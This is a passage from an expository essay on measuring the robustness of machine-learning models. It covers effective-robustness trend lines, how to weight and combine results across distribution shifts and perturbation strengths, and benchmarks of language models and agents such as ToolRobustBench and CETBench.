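The example also shows that the trend is a poor guide to inherent difficulty. Without the random push, the best classifier before the change is still the best afterwards, so its whole loss is unavoidable, and it lies on the same line as all the others. On ImageNetV2 the models fall just as close to a line, but trained people kept their accuracy there, so much of the models' loss was avoidable. An effective robustness of zero therefore means that a system loses as much as is usual for models of its kind, and that loss may be close to the smallest possible or far above it.

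Under some changes, losses vary too much between systems for any one loss to be typical. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides on slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one. A trend line would predict the same accuracy for all of these ordinary models, so it would be wrong by more than 20 points for at least one of them. A new model could therefore have an effective robustness of 20 points on this test without being unusual.

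Random noise in CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. The mathematical case suggests this happened because the noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same shape as the variation in the original images, the R² rose to 0.93. That supports the explanation for this one corruption, but they don't claim to know in general which changes will produce a line.

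The way a test is built can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single straight line fitted to all the models would therefore make some look robust or fragile only because of which model was used to select the images.

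### Models trained on different data

Baseline accuracy is a fair starting point only if the baseline test is equally similar to every model's training data. That was nearly true when most classifiers were trained on ImageNet, but it is not true of CLIP, OpenAI's method for training a model to match pictures with their captions. A CLIP model can classify a photograph without any training on the classes, by choosing the class name that fits best. CLIP models looked exceptionally robust when measured against the trend for ImageNet models.

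This verdict depends on the baseline test, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the changed condition. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures. In both comparisons, the models that had not trained on the baseline data looked more robust because their baseline scores were lower, so the trend predicted lower ImageNetV2 accuracy for them.

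Their solution is to use a baseline test for each source of training data and to fit a plane instead of a line. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two baseline tests, the prediction β satisfies

ln(β / (1 − β)) = w₁ ln(x / (1 − x)) + w₂ ln(y / (1 − y)) + b.

With ImageNet as the only baseline, average effective robustness over four changed test sets was 5.96 points for CLIP models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned images from the web, and −5.05 for ImageNet models. With both baselines, the averages were 0.00 and −0.02. Using both baselines also raised the R² on a test set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons from 0.22 to 0.98.

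These averages had to shrink somewhat, because the plane was fitted to the same models and a second baseline gives the fit more freedom. Downloaded CLIP models not used in the fit are a better check. For the ones trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. It was still 7.5 points on the paintings and sculptures, so the second baseline explains most of the advantage there but not all.

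Others still use ImageNet alone as the baseline. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP*, report both effective robustness and retention. CLIP models ranked highest on both measures, followed by the same models after further training on ImageNet, and then by models trained only on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues know of the result with two baselines but regard the advantage over ImageNet models as beyond doubt. The two papers disagree less than it seems, since both trace the advantage to the training data. The single baseline is useful for predicting how a model with a known ImageNet score will do on sketches, and CLIP models do keep more of that score. The second baseline is needed to find out whether matching pictures with captions is a better way to train, and most of the apparent benefit disappears when it is used.

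How much the extra data helps depends on how conditions change. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a trend to 78 models trained only on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models first trained on other, often much larger, collections. On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 was more than 1.8 points above the trend, although the largest was trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, some of the 55 were far above the trend.

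Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier training helps with unfamiliar inputs but does not correct a misleading pattern in the later training data. They tested this by tinting ImageNet pictures. When the tint was correlated with the class in training but not in the test, models with earlier training were no more robust than the trend. When random tints appeared only in the test, these models were well above the trend. The distinction is similar to DISDE's between familiar and unfamiliar cases, but here it explains why the same model can have a high ρ for one change and a ρ near zero for another.

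### A good trend can hide a reversal

A tight trend line suggests that a developer who improves baseline accuracy will also improve average accuracy in the changed condition, but an average over a whole test set can hide losses on some kinds of cases. Suppose a weaker model reads 56 of 70 ordinary X-rays correctly and 9 of 30 unusual ones, while a stronger model reads 49 and 27 correctly. The stronger model is better overall, by 76 to 65, but worse on the ordinary X-rays, which make up 70 of the 100.

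Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in real test sets. They trained between several hundred and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which images each model got right. They then used an optimisation program to search for the subset of test images on which models with higher baseline accuracy had lower accuracy in the changed condition. To guard against chance patterns, they checked each subset on models not used in the search.

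In one task, models had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any disease, and the test images came from a hospital system absent from the training data. Across all 71,433 test images, baseline accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital had a correlation of 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77 per cent of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Models with higher baseline accuracy tended to do worse on this subset, but they did so much better on the remaining 23 per cent that the overall correlation was positive. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subset was not just a collection of difficult images.

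The result varied a lot between datasets. For object recognition across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6 per cent of the test images. Because the program searched for reversals, its success shows that they exist, but not how often a hospital would encounter them. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in a preprint that the positive trend is often an artefact of averaging, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it can be one, which is easier to defend.

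A companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, uses theory to derive the conditions under which a change exposes a model's reliance on misleading shortcuts, and shows that the positive trend disappears under those conditions. Most of the well-known test sets it examined still had the trend, which suggests that they are poor tests for this weakness. This is a problem for effective robustness, which works best on those same test sets. Evaluators concerned about shortcuts should look at the subgroups separately, even when the overall fit is excellent.

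### A reference group that ages

The trend depends on the models chosen to fit it. In the invented example, ordinary models lost half their odds of a correct answer, and the version trained on more varied images was 4.6 points above the trend. Suppose that a few years later ordinary models lose only a quarter of their odds. For a baseline accuracy of 84 per cent, the new trend predicts 79.7 per cent instead of 72.4, so the same classifier, still at 77 per cent, is now 2.7 points below the trend. A fixed reference such as AlexNet avoids this problem and keeps scores from different years comparable, but beating a network from 2012 is no longer much evidence of robustness.

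The changed test sets also become outdated. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark partly because the older variations on ImageNet have become easier for models trained on huge web datasets. Such a model may have learned from many sketches and cartoons, so a test of sketches may no longer be much of a change for it. Shi and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own test sets.

Models trained on large datasets can still lose accuracy when images are corrupted, however. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), a blur like frosted glass reduced a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4 per cent. The paper also fits a line to predict accuracy, but each point is a different image perturbation rather than a different model. The line can therefore predict which perturbations will reduce this model's accuracy most, but it can't show whether another model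 of the same accuracy would have lost less.

Effective robustness is still largely untested in today's leading language models. Salaudeen and colleagues studied language models ranging from BERT to GPT-2, both released before 2020. They also tested newer models that combine images and text, without training them on the tasks. They found strong positive trends even on the subsets chosen to show a reversal, with correlations of at least 0.62. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the baseline and changed images may have been equally unfamiliar to these models, or the models may have trained on both.

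Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, which an evaluator must know to use the method with several baselines. An evaluator can still plot a commercial model against a named group of downloadable ones and report how far above or below their trend it falls. But if it falls well above, people outside the company usually can't tell whether the model copes better with change or had already seen something like the test.

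## Which changes are tested and how the results are combined

A trend line describes what one change does to many models. The same model can look much better or worse under a different change, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with sketches and new photographs. Anyone who wants a single figure for a system's robustness therefore has to choose which changes to test, how strong to make them and how to combine the results.

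Biologists have the same problem. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, point out that nobody can answer "Are bacteria robust?" as it stands. They ask researchers to specify much the same things as Freiesleben and Grote do, such as which property of the bacteria should stay stable and under which disturbances. Two studies that specify these things differently can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

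### Kitano's formula

Kitano (2007), in *Towards a theory of biological robustness*, put the choice of disturbances into a formula. The robustness of a system's function over a set P of perturbations is

R = ∫ ψ(p) D(p) dp, taken over every p in P.

Here p is one particular perturbation, ψ(p) is its probability, and D(p) is how much of its function the system keeps under that perturbation. The integral multiplies ψ(p) by D(p) for each perturbation and adds up the results. For a finite list of perturbations, it is an ordinary weighted sum.

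D(p) is zero if the function falls below a set criterion. Otherwise it equals retention, which is performance under the perturbation divided by undisturbed performance. In Kitano's example, a cell's production of ATP, the molecule that supplies it with energy, falls by 20 per cent, so D(p) is 0.8.

Setting D to zero is useful when a measurement would be misleading. *On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* (Brim, Česka and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an organism that can no longer control its temperature and takes on that of its surroundings. In a warm room, its temperature might still look healthy. An evaluator could likewise set D to zero for a vehicle that completes its trips in heavy traffic only by running red lights.

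The formula also gives a system a higher score when a change improves its performance. Brim and colleagues imagine that two degrees of warming raises a mouse's offspring from 20 to 22 a year and a sequoia's seedlings from 1,000 to 1,200. They call the sequoia more robust because its D is 1.2 and the mouse's is 1.1, although the sequoia's output changed more. In a weighted sum, such a gain can offset a loss under another perturbation. An evaluator who cares only about losses can prevent this by capping D at one.

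### Two vehicles in two cities

Suppose an evaluator tests two self-driving vehicles in rain, at night and at roadworks. The table shows each vehicle's retention and the weights two cities might assign to each condition.

| Condition | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Weight in a rainy city | Weight in a city rebuilding its roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Night | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
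| Roadworks | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the rainy city, vehicle A scores 0.89 and vehicle B scores 0.825. In the city that is rebuilding its roads, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.78. B's worst result is also better than A's, at 0.75 compared with 0.50.

An operator may not need exact weights to choose between A and B. A scores 0.10 higher than B in both rain and darkness, while B scores 0.25 higher at roadworks. A therefore has the higher combined score whenever roadworks have a weight below two sevenths (about 29 per cent), however the remaining weight is divided between rain and darkness. An operator who knows that roadworks affect about one difficult trip in ten can choose A without estimating the other two weights.

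Giving every condition the same weight is still a choice about how much each one counts. With equal weights, B leads by 0.80 to 0.78. But if the evaluator splits rain into drizzle and downpour, and both vehicles do as well in each as they did in rain, A leads by 0.825 to 0.8125 because rain now counts twice. Similarly, if a benchmark includes many versions of one kind of change, that kind counts more in its unweighted average.

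### Dominance and partial order

One system *dominates* another over a change set if it does at least as well under every change and better under at least one. Suppose a third vehicle, C, has a retention of 0.80 in rain, 0.78 at night and 0.45 at roadworks. A and B both dominate C, so no choice of weights can put C ahead of either. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and each leads under some weights.

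Measuring robustness to several changes often gives only a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. Combining the results into a single score ranks all the systems, but the weights determine the order of the pairs that were unranked.

Adding a change to the set can end a system's dominance, so dominance becomes rarer as the set grows. Kitano compares a modern airliner with the Wright brothers' Flyer. The airliner copes far better with turbulence and broken parts, but it depends on electric controls, so a total power failure would be disastrous for it but wouldn't affect the Flyer, which had no electrical system. Kitano asks, but doesn't answer, whether robustness might be conserved, so that tuning a system to withstand some disturbances always makes it equally more fragile to others. Robustness isn't conserved over a limited change set, at least, since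 C loses more than A under all three changes.

Unranked pairs are common in real tests. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven language models on tasks that require calling a software tool, such as one that looks up the weather or plans a route. They used four families of changes, which disguised the tools' names and descriptions, muddled the user's request, damaged the data that a tool returned, or simulated timeouts and other faults. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed every task in the baseline condition, so their success rates after the changes are also their retention:

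| What changed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 0.968 | 0.926 |
| User's request | 0.785 | 0.809 |
| Data returned by the tool | 0.568 | 0.512 |
| Faults while the tool runs | 0.745 | 0.748 |
| Average of the four | 0.766 | 0.749 |

Claude has the higher average, but neither model dominates. DeepSeek would have the higher average if muddled requests had a weight above about 57 per cent and the other three families shared the rest equally. DeepSeek's lead under faults is a single task out of 432, so chance can easily break dominance when two systems are close. Among all seven models, only 7 of the 21 possible pairs have one model with a higher success rate than the other in all four families.

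Zheng and colleagues weight the four families equally in their overall score. Two of the families, muddled requests and damaged data, contain four subtypes of change each, and the other two contain three each. Counting all the changed tasks equally would therefore give the first two more weight, and would lower the seven models' average from 0.709 to 0.695. The models rank in the same order either way. Rankings are less stable in other benchmarks such as Brittlebench, where switching from one alteration to another often reordered the models.

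### Averages, worst cases and measures in between

A weighted average suits an operator who runs many trips and knows roughly how often each condition occurs. It is a poor guide when many good results can't make up for one bad one, because even a very large loss may barely lower the average if its weight is small. In the rainy city, vehicle A's average is 0.89 even though it loses half its performance at roadworks.

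The worst case is the lowest performance under any change in the set. Engineers often design for it directly. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, an overview of methods for wireless systems, write h(x, ξ) for the cost of using design x in conditions ξ. The designer then solves

min over x of max over ξ of h(x, ξ),

where ξ ranges over a chosen set of possible conditions. For each design, the inner part finds the conditions in which it does worst. The outer part picks the design whose worst cost is lowest.

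Scoring systems by their worst case requires no weights, but the result depends heavily on which changes are in the set. If the evaluator added a flooded road that no vehicle could cross, A and B would both score zero, and the measure would no longer distinguish between them. Designing for the worst case can also reduce performance in ordinary conditions. Wang and colleagues illustrate robust design with a driver who keeps to a low speed however thick the fog is, which is safe in dense fog but needlessly slow on a clear day.

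A worst-case score also depends on whether the evaluator picks the worst condition overall or the worst one for each route. Suppose a vehicle completes all 100 routes in good conditions, but rain, darkness and roadworks each make it fail on ten routes, with no overlap. It scores 90 per cent in each of these conditions, so its score in the worst condition overall is 90 per cent. If the evaluator instead picks the worst condition for each route, the vehicle fails on 30 routes and scores 70 per cent. Two papers could therefore report worst-case scores of 90 and 70 per cent for the same vehicle.

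Researchers have also proposed compromises between the average and the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue for a sliding scale between random changes and the most harmful one. One way to build such a scale is to raise each loss to a power q before averaging. If ℓᵢ is the loss under change i (one minus retention) and wᵢ is its weight, the combined loss is

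L = (Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ^q)^(1/q).

When q is 1, this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest loss counts for more, and in the limit it is the only one that counts. Here are the results with the rainy city's weights, where a lower number is better:

| q | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.110 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.182 |
| No limit (worst case) | 0.500 | 0.250 |

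B overtakes A at some value of q between 2 and 3. The choice of q reflects a judgment about how much worse one large loss is than several small ones, and the test results can't determine that.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also seeks a middle way, because training against the worst case can be too conservative and lower performance too much in normal conditions. A simple measure of this sort is the weighted share of changes under which a system does well enough. Brim and colleagues include it among their versions of Kitano's formula, with D equal to 1 if the system meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. In the rainy city, A keeps at least 85 per cent of its performance in 90 per cent of cases, while B does so in only 60 per cent. If the requirement is 75 per cent, B meets it in every case and A still meets it in only 90 per cent.

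Brim and colleagues also suggest measuring how much performance varies across the perturbations, so that researchers can tell a steady system from an uneven one with the same average. Like output consistency, this measure can supplement the average but not replace it.

### Searching for the worst case

An evaluator can test all three conditions in the vehicle example, but not every possible arrangement of cones, barriers and signs at a roadworks. *Adversarial testing* is a search for the arrangements that reduce performance the most. The lowest performance it finds is only an upper limit on the true worst-case performance, because a longer or better search might find an arrangement that reduces it further.

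If a vehicle fails at 2 per cent of all possible roadworks layouts, a tester who tries ten layouts at random has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. With 100 layouts the chance is still 13 per cent. A tester who uses each result to choose the next layout may find a failure much sooner, by moving the cones a little further in whichever direction made the vehicle hesitate.

A good result in an adversarial test can therefore mean that the system is robust or that the search was weak. To judge the result, a reader needs to know how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the system and whether they adapted their method to it. A comparison can be unfair even when the testers put equal effort into each system, because a method developed on vehicle A may miss the weak points of vehicle B and make B look better than it is. For some systems, a mathematical proof can replace the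 search by guaranteeing that no change within a fixed distance of an input alters the answer.

### Performance as the change gets stronger

Most changes come in different strengths, such as light and heavy rain. An evaluator can test a system at several strengths and plot its performance against them. The curve shows whether performance declines gradually or suddenly, which a single average can't show.

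ToolRobustBench has three strengths, called light, medium and heavy. Average success across the seven models fell from 0.979 in the baseline condition to 0.869, 0.724 and 0.491. The averages also hide a crossing between the two leading models. These are their success rates when a tool returned damaged data:

| Strength | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 | 1.000 |
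| Light | 0.661 | 0.719 |
| Medium | 0.625 | 0.589 |
| Heavy | 0.417 | 0.229 |

DeepSeek does better than Claude with slightly damaged data and much worse with badly damaged data. Across all the changed tasks, DeepSeek also leads at light strength, by 0.917 to 0.890, while Claude leads at medium and heavy. A benchmark that tested only light changes would have ranked DeepSeek above Claude instead of below it.

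Performance can also improve when a change is made more severe, even though the more severe version is meant to be harder. Zheng and colleagues found that success did not fall steadily for every subtype. Some heavy faults came with a clear error message, which models could interpret more easily than a weaker fault that mixed old and new data.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, at up to five levels of strength, and tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on them. Six kinds of alteration, including paraphrases, typos, irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions, leave the correct answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to point that out. She summarises each curve of accuracy against strength by its *collapse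 point*, the lowest strength at which accuracy falls below 80 per cent of the model's own baseline.

Accuracy averaged over all seven kinds held up fairly well until level 4, then dropped sharply. Between the baseline and level 5, it fell from 0.98 to 0.65 for o4-mini, the strongest model, and from 0.94 to 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Golsefid attributes most of the final drop to unanswerable questions with an impossible premise, which appear only at level 5. o4-mini and two other models identified the problem in these questions only 7 or 8 per cent of the time. The averages alone therefore don't show that models tolerate moderate change and break under severe change.

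The five levels of unanswerable questions are different types of question, not increasing amounts of the same change. Level 1 questions leave out necessary information, and the models noticed this at least 92 per cent of the time. The sharp drop in performance is real, but its position on the curve depends on the numbering, and it would have appeared at level 1 if Golsefid had numbered the types in the opposite order.

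### Why equal levels need not be equally hard

For most of the other alterations, Golsefid assigns levels by measuring how much of the text changed. She scores each altered problem as

1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. This is better than trusting the program that wrote the alterations, because a problem meant for level 3 moves to level 2 if its text changed too little. But the score measures changed text, not difficulty. Padding that doubles a problem's length scores 0.33 even though every original word is still there. A paraphrase of the same length that replaces a third of the characters also scores 0.33. Golsefid also sets separate score ranges for each kind of alteration, so level 3 padding and level 3 typos need not even involve the same amount of changed text.

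Which alterations are hard depends on the model. GPT-4o mini fell below 80 per cent of its baseline at the first level of irrelevant sentences and at the third level of padding, but never with typos. Phi-4 mini fell below that threshold at the second level of typos, but never with irrelevant sentences or padding. A single scale of strength therefore could not match the difficulty of these alterations for both models.

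Zheng and colleagues instead set their levels by giving each type of alteration a strength score in advance. A program then checked that each heavy version scored higher than the medium one. For example, replacing the tool name "get_weather" with another readable name counts as weak, while replacing it with an internal code counts as strong. This makes the levels reproducible, but the scores still reflect the designers' judgment of what should be hard.

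Stronger changes can also lower the best possible performance. In the hardest subtype of ToolRobustBench, the tool's reply is missing some data. Human annotators judged that the right answer could still be at least partly recovered from the reply in all 20 light examples, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. If no system could have answered the other 13 heavy examples, and the 20 are typical of the subtype, this subtype alone would account for about 5 points of the 49-point drop in average success between the baseline and heavy changes.

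People probably do better than models on this subtype, but Zheng and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the gap. They compare the annotators' overall figure of 68 per cent with the best model's success rate of 28 per cent. The annotators' figure counts answers they judged at least partly recoverable, while the models had to give the complete answer.

An evaluator could instead set the levels by how much people's performance drops, so that any type of level 3 change lowers careful readers' scores by the same number of points. That would take many more human tests than either study ran. Using a group of ordinary models would be cheaper, but the levels would depend on which models were chosen, as GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini illustrate.

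### Changes that occur together

Rain, darkness and roadworks can all affect the same trip, and testing each one separately doesn't show their combined effect. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes. At medium strength, average success was 0.448 for the pairs and 0.621 for the more harmful change in each pair on its own. At heavy strength, the figures were 0.200 and 0.292.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that results for single changes don't predict results for pairs. However, we should expect some additional loss from pairs. If two changes caused failures independently, the success rate under both would be the product of the separate rates. The published averages give a product of roughly 0.55 at medium strength and 0.21 at heavy strength. Heavy pairs did about as much damage as independent failures would, and only medium pairs did clearly more. This is a rough check, because the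 product of two averages can differ from the average of the products.

Some pairs departed from the pattern, in both directions. Models did especially badly when similar-sounding tools came with misleading data. But at heavy strength, vague tool descriptions combined with a distracting request did 11 points less damage than the more harmful of the two did alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute such reversals to scores near the minimum or to clearer clues in the combined version. An operator whose vehicles often drive through roadworks on rainy nights should therefore test that combination and weight it separately.

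## Whether robustness is more than being good at the task

Testing many changes at several strengths takes a lot of work, and much of it would be unnecessary if robustness came with being good at the task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model answers steadily once it has mastered a task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy can't stand in for robustness. They study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser.

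Both papers report extensive measurements, but not of the same property.

### Consistency on easy and hard tasks

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest were IMDB, where a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a text. The others were MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, GPQA, and RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers.

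Each question came in 24 versions. These combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of noise (none, spaces replaced by a character such as a tab, or random strings around the prompt) and two temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. The team measured output consistency, so a question failed if even one of its 24 answers differed from the rest.

Average accuracy ranged from 97 per cent on IMDB to 45 per cent on GPQA, and the models were also most consistent on IMDB and least consistent on GPQA. When the team plotted consistency against accuracy for every model on every dataset, a straight line explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in consistency. Its slope was 1.05, so each extra point of accuracy came with about one extra point of consistency.

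Two of OpenAI's open-weight models do not fit this pattern. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 per cent of questions and the smaller on 56. On MMLU, they differed by six points in accuracy and about 40 in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models can differ in inherent robustness, but consider this effect modest compared with the overall trend.

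For most of their models that seems right. A rough calculation from the published accuracies and the slope implies that results typically lie about six points from the line, and that the two gaps between the gpt-oss models account for at least two fifths of the variance that accuracy doesn't explain. But the 92.4 per cent is partly due to the wide range of difficulty across the tasks, which run from film reviews to graduate-level science. A buyer choosing between two models for one task needs to know how they differ on that task, and on BoolQ the buyer could not have predicted the 22-point gap from accuracy.

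The team also analysed ToRR, an earlier benchmark of ten datasets with questions about tables. Its robustness score is one minus the average range of a model's scores on the different versions of a question. Across the ten datasets, average accuracy and average robustness had a correlation of 0.91.

The relation between accuracy and robustness can disappear within a single dataset. On FinQA, one of the harder datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4 per cent and the highest robustness of all 14 models, 0.63. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model, scored 0.59 for robustness. The correlation across the 14 models is about −0.1, but it rises to about 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B. This is the floor effect again, because a model that fails every version of a question has a range of zero.

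### How much of the agreement is arithmetic

Accuracy and consistency are not independent measurements. When a question has one right answer, a model that gets all 24 versions right has also given the same answer 24 times. In the main analysis, accuracy is also an average over the 24 versions, so if tabs between the words confuse a model, it looks less competent as well as less consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare models' consistency with a chance baseline, which assumes that a model with accuracy p has probability p of getting each version of each question right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 24 versions right is then p²⁴, which is 29 per cent for a model with 95 per cent accuracy and below 0.5 per cent for one with 80 per cent accuracy. On IMDB, the baseline was between 33 and 54 per cent, but real models were consistent on 81 to 94 per cent of reviews.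 On BoolQ, they exceeded the baseline by 63 percentage points on average.

High accuracy does not mathematically guarantee high consistency. A model that answers 24 versions of each of 100 questions gives 2,400 answers. At 95 per cent accuracy, 120 of them are wrong. If all 120 are answers to the same five questions, and the model repeats the same wrong answer to every version of a question, its consistency is 100 per cent. If every question instead has at least one wrong answer, no question gets the same answer in all 24 versions, and consistency is zero.

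But the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. On any test with both easy and hard questions, the errors will cluster on the hard ones. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that some questions are harder for models than others, not that mastery makes models robust.

Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary randomness, as in Brittlebench, so a more informative baseline would be to ask each question 24 times in the same words. If gpt-oss-20b's answers varied just as much on identical questions, the inconsistency would come from randomness and not sensitivity to wording.

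The IMDB results also raise a doubt about Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' suggestion to practitioners that very high accuracy indicates a model is ready for reliable use. The models got only 3 to 5 per cent of the IMDB answers wrong, yet they changed their answer at least once on 6 to 19 per cent of the reviews. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this inconsistency, and whether it is acceptable depends on the application.

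### Agents that meet faults, new interfaces and rephrased requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, which span three levels of difficulty and require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26.

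They tested faults, changes of environment and changes of prompt. A program made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and it altered the names and data formats that tools use. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that kept its meaning. The score for each kind of change is retention, capped at 1 so that an improvement can't raise it further.

Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench for robustness to both faults and changed interfaces, and nearly as high on GAIA. They differed much more on rephrased requests. Most of the leading models handled these well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to a different web search and take it further off course at each step.

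They also compared the three levels of GAIA and found no systematic relation between robustness and difficulty. They infer that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its ability to reason about a particular task. This inference contradicts Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

The evidence for this inference is weak. Faults and changed interfaces hardly hurt most models at any difficulty level, so there was little variation in these scores that difficulty could explain. Rephrasing did produce variation, but Rabanser and colleagues exclude it when they describe the robustness scores as stable across levels. Some of their other results suggest that robustness reflects competence, since it generally improved with model size and, on GAIA, also over time and with accuracy.

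Capping retention at 1 can make robustness appear linked to accuracy when it isn't. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of 26 tasks, a change in conditions has no effect on it, and an evaluator runs every task five times in each condition. By chance, the measured retention will sometimes be above 1 and sometimes below it. The cap lowers only the values above 1, so the average comes out at about 0.95. For a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the average would be about 0.98, so the weaker model looks less robust only because its results are noisier.

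### The same answers under two metrics

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. Output consistency has a direct arithmetical link with accuracy, which retention removes by dividing by baseline accuracy.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' data show that retention and consistency can differ widely. They found that none of the four settings they varied had more than a very small effect on accuracy. On GPQA, the dataset where consistency was lowest, the three kinds of noise moved the nine models' average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so retention would have been close to 1 on average. The changes made models switch answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. They therefore describe the changes as arbitrary noise.

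Rabanser and colleagues use a measure closer to output consistency, which they list separately from robustness. They run an agent on the same task several times under identical conditions, and if it succeeds in a share p of the runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Small models often scored as high as large ones or higher, and some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. So a system can be consistent without being good at the task, if the metric counts repeated failure as consistent.

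Comparing models with equal baseline accuracy avoids most of these problems. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same baseline accuracy, but in the worst case, padding the prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 15 points more than Claude's. This is a difference in robustness on any scale, and baseline accuracy doesn't explain it.

### Comparing programs at five levels of difficulty

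If robustness depends on competence, models should lose more performance on harder tasks. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, report a result that seems to contradict this. In their benchmark, CETBench, a model must judge whether two programs always produce the same output. The team took the programs from coding competitions and applied up to five edits to each pair, such as renaming a variable or swapping the branches of a condition. Half of the edited pairs contained an edit that broke a program, and the others contained only harmless edits.

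They repeated the test with problems at five difficulty ratings and concluded that the drop stayed constant, although GPT-4o's results fluctuated. These are the results for two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Mistral 7B. Accuracies are in per cent and drops in percentage points:

| Rating | Qwen, original pairs | Drop | Balanced drop | Mistral, original pairs | Drop | Balanced drop |
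|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 80.6 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 76.3 | 19.7 | 8.0 |
| 1200 | 76.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 | 66.9 | 20.6 | 3.7 |
| 1600 | 78.1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 65.5 | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| 1900 | 74.8 | 12.7 | 5.4 | 66.7 | 20.5 | 3.9 |
| 2200 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 58.2 | 17.8 | −1.5 |

The balanced drop is necessary because the edits change how often "yes" is the right answer. Half of the original pairs are equivalent, but only a quarter of the edited pairs are, because a breaking edit makes an equivalent pair non-equivalent. A third model, DeepSeek-Coder, answered "yes" to almost everything both before and after the edits, yet its accuracy fell from about 51 to about 26 per cent at the lowest rating. This drop disappears when equivalent and non-equivalent pairs are given equal weight.

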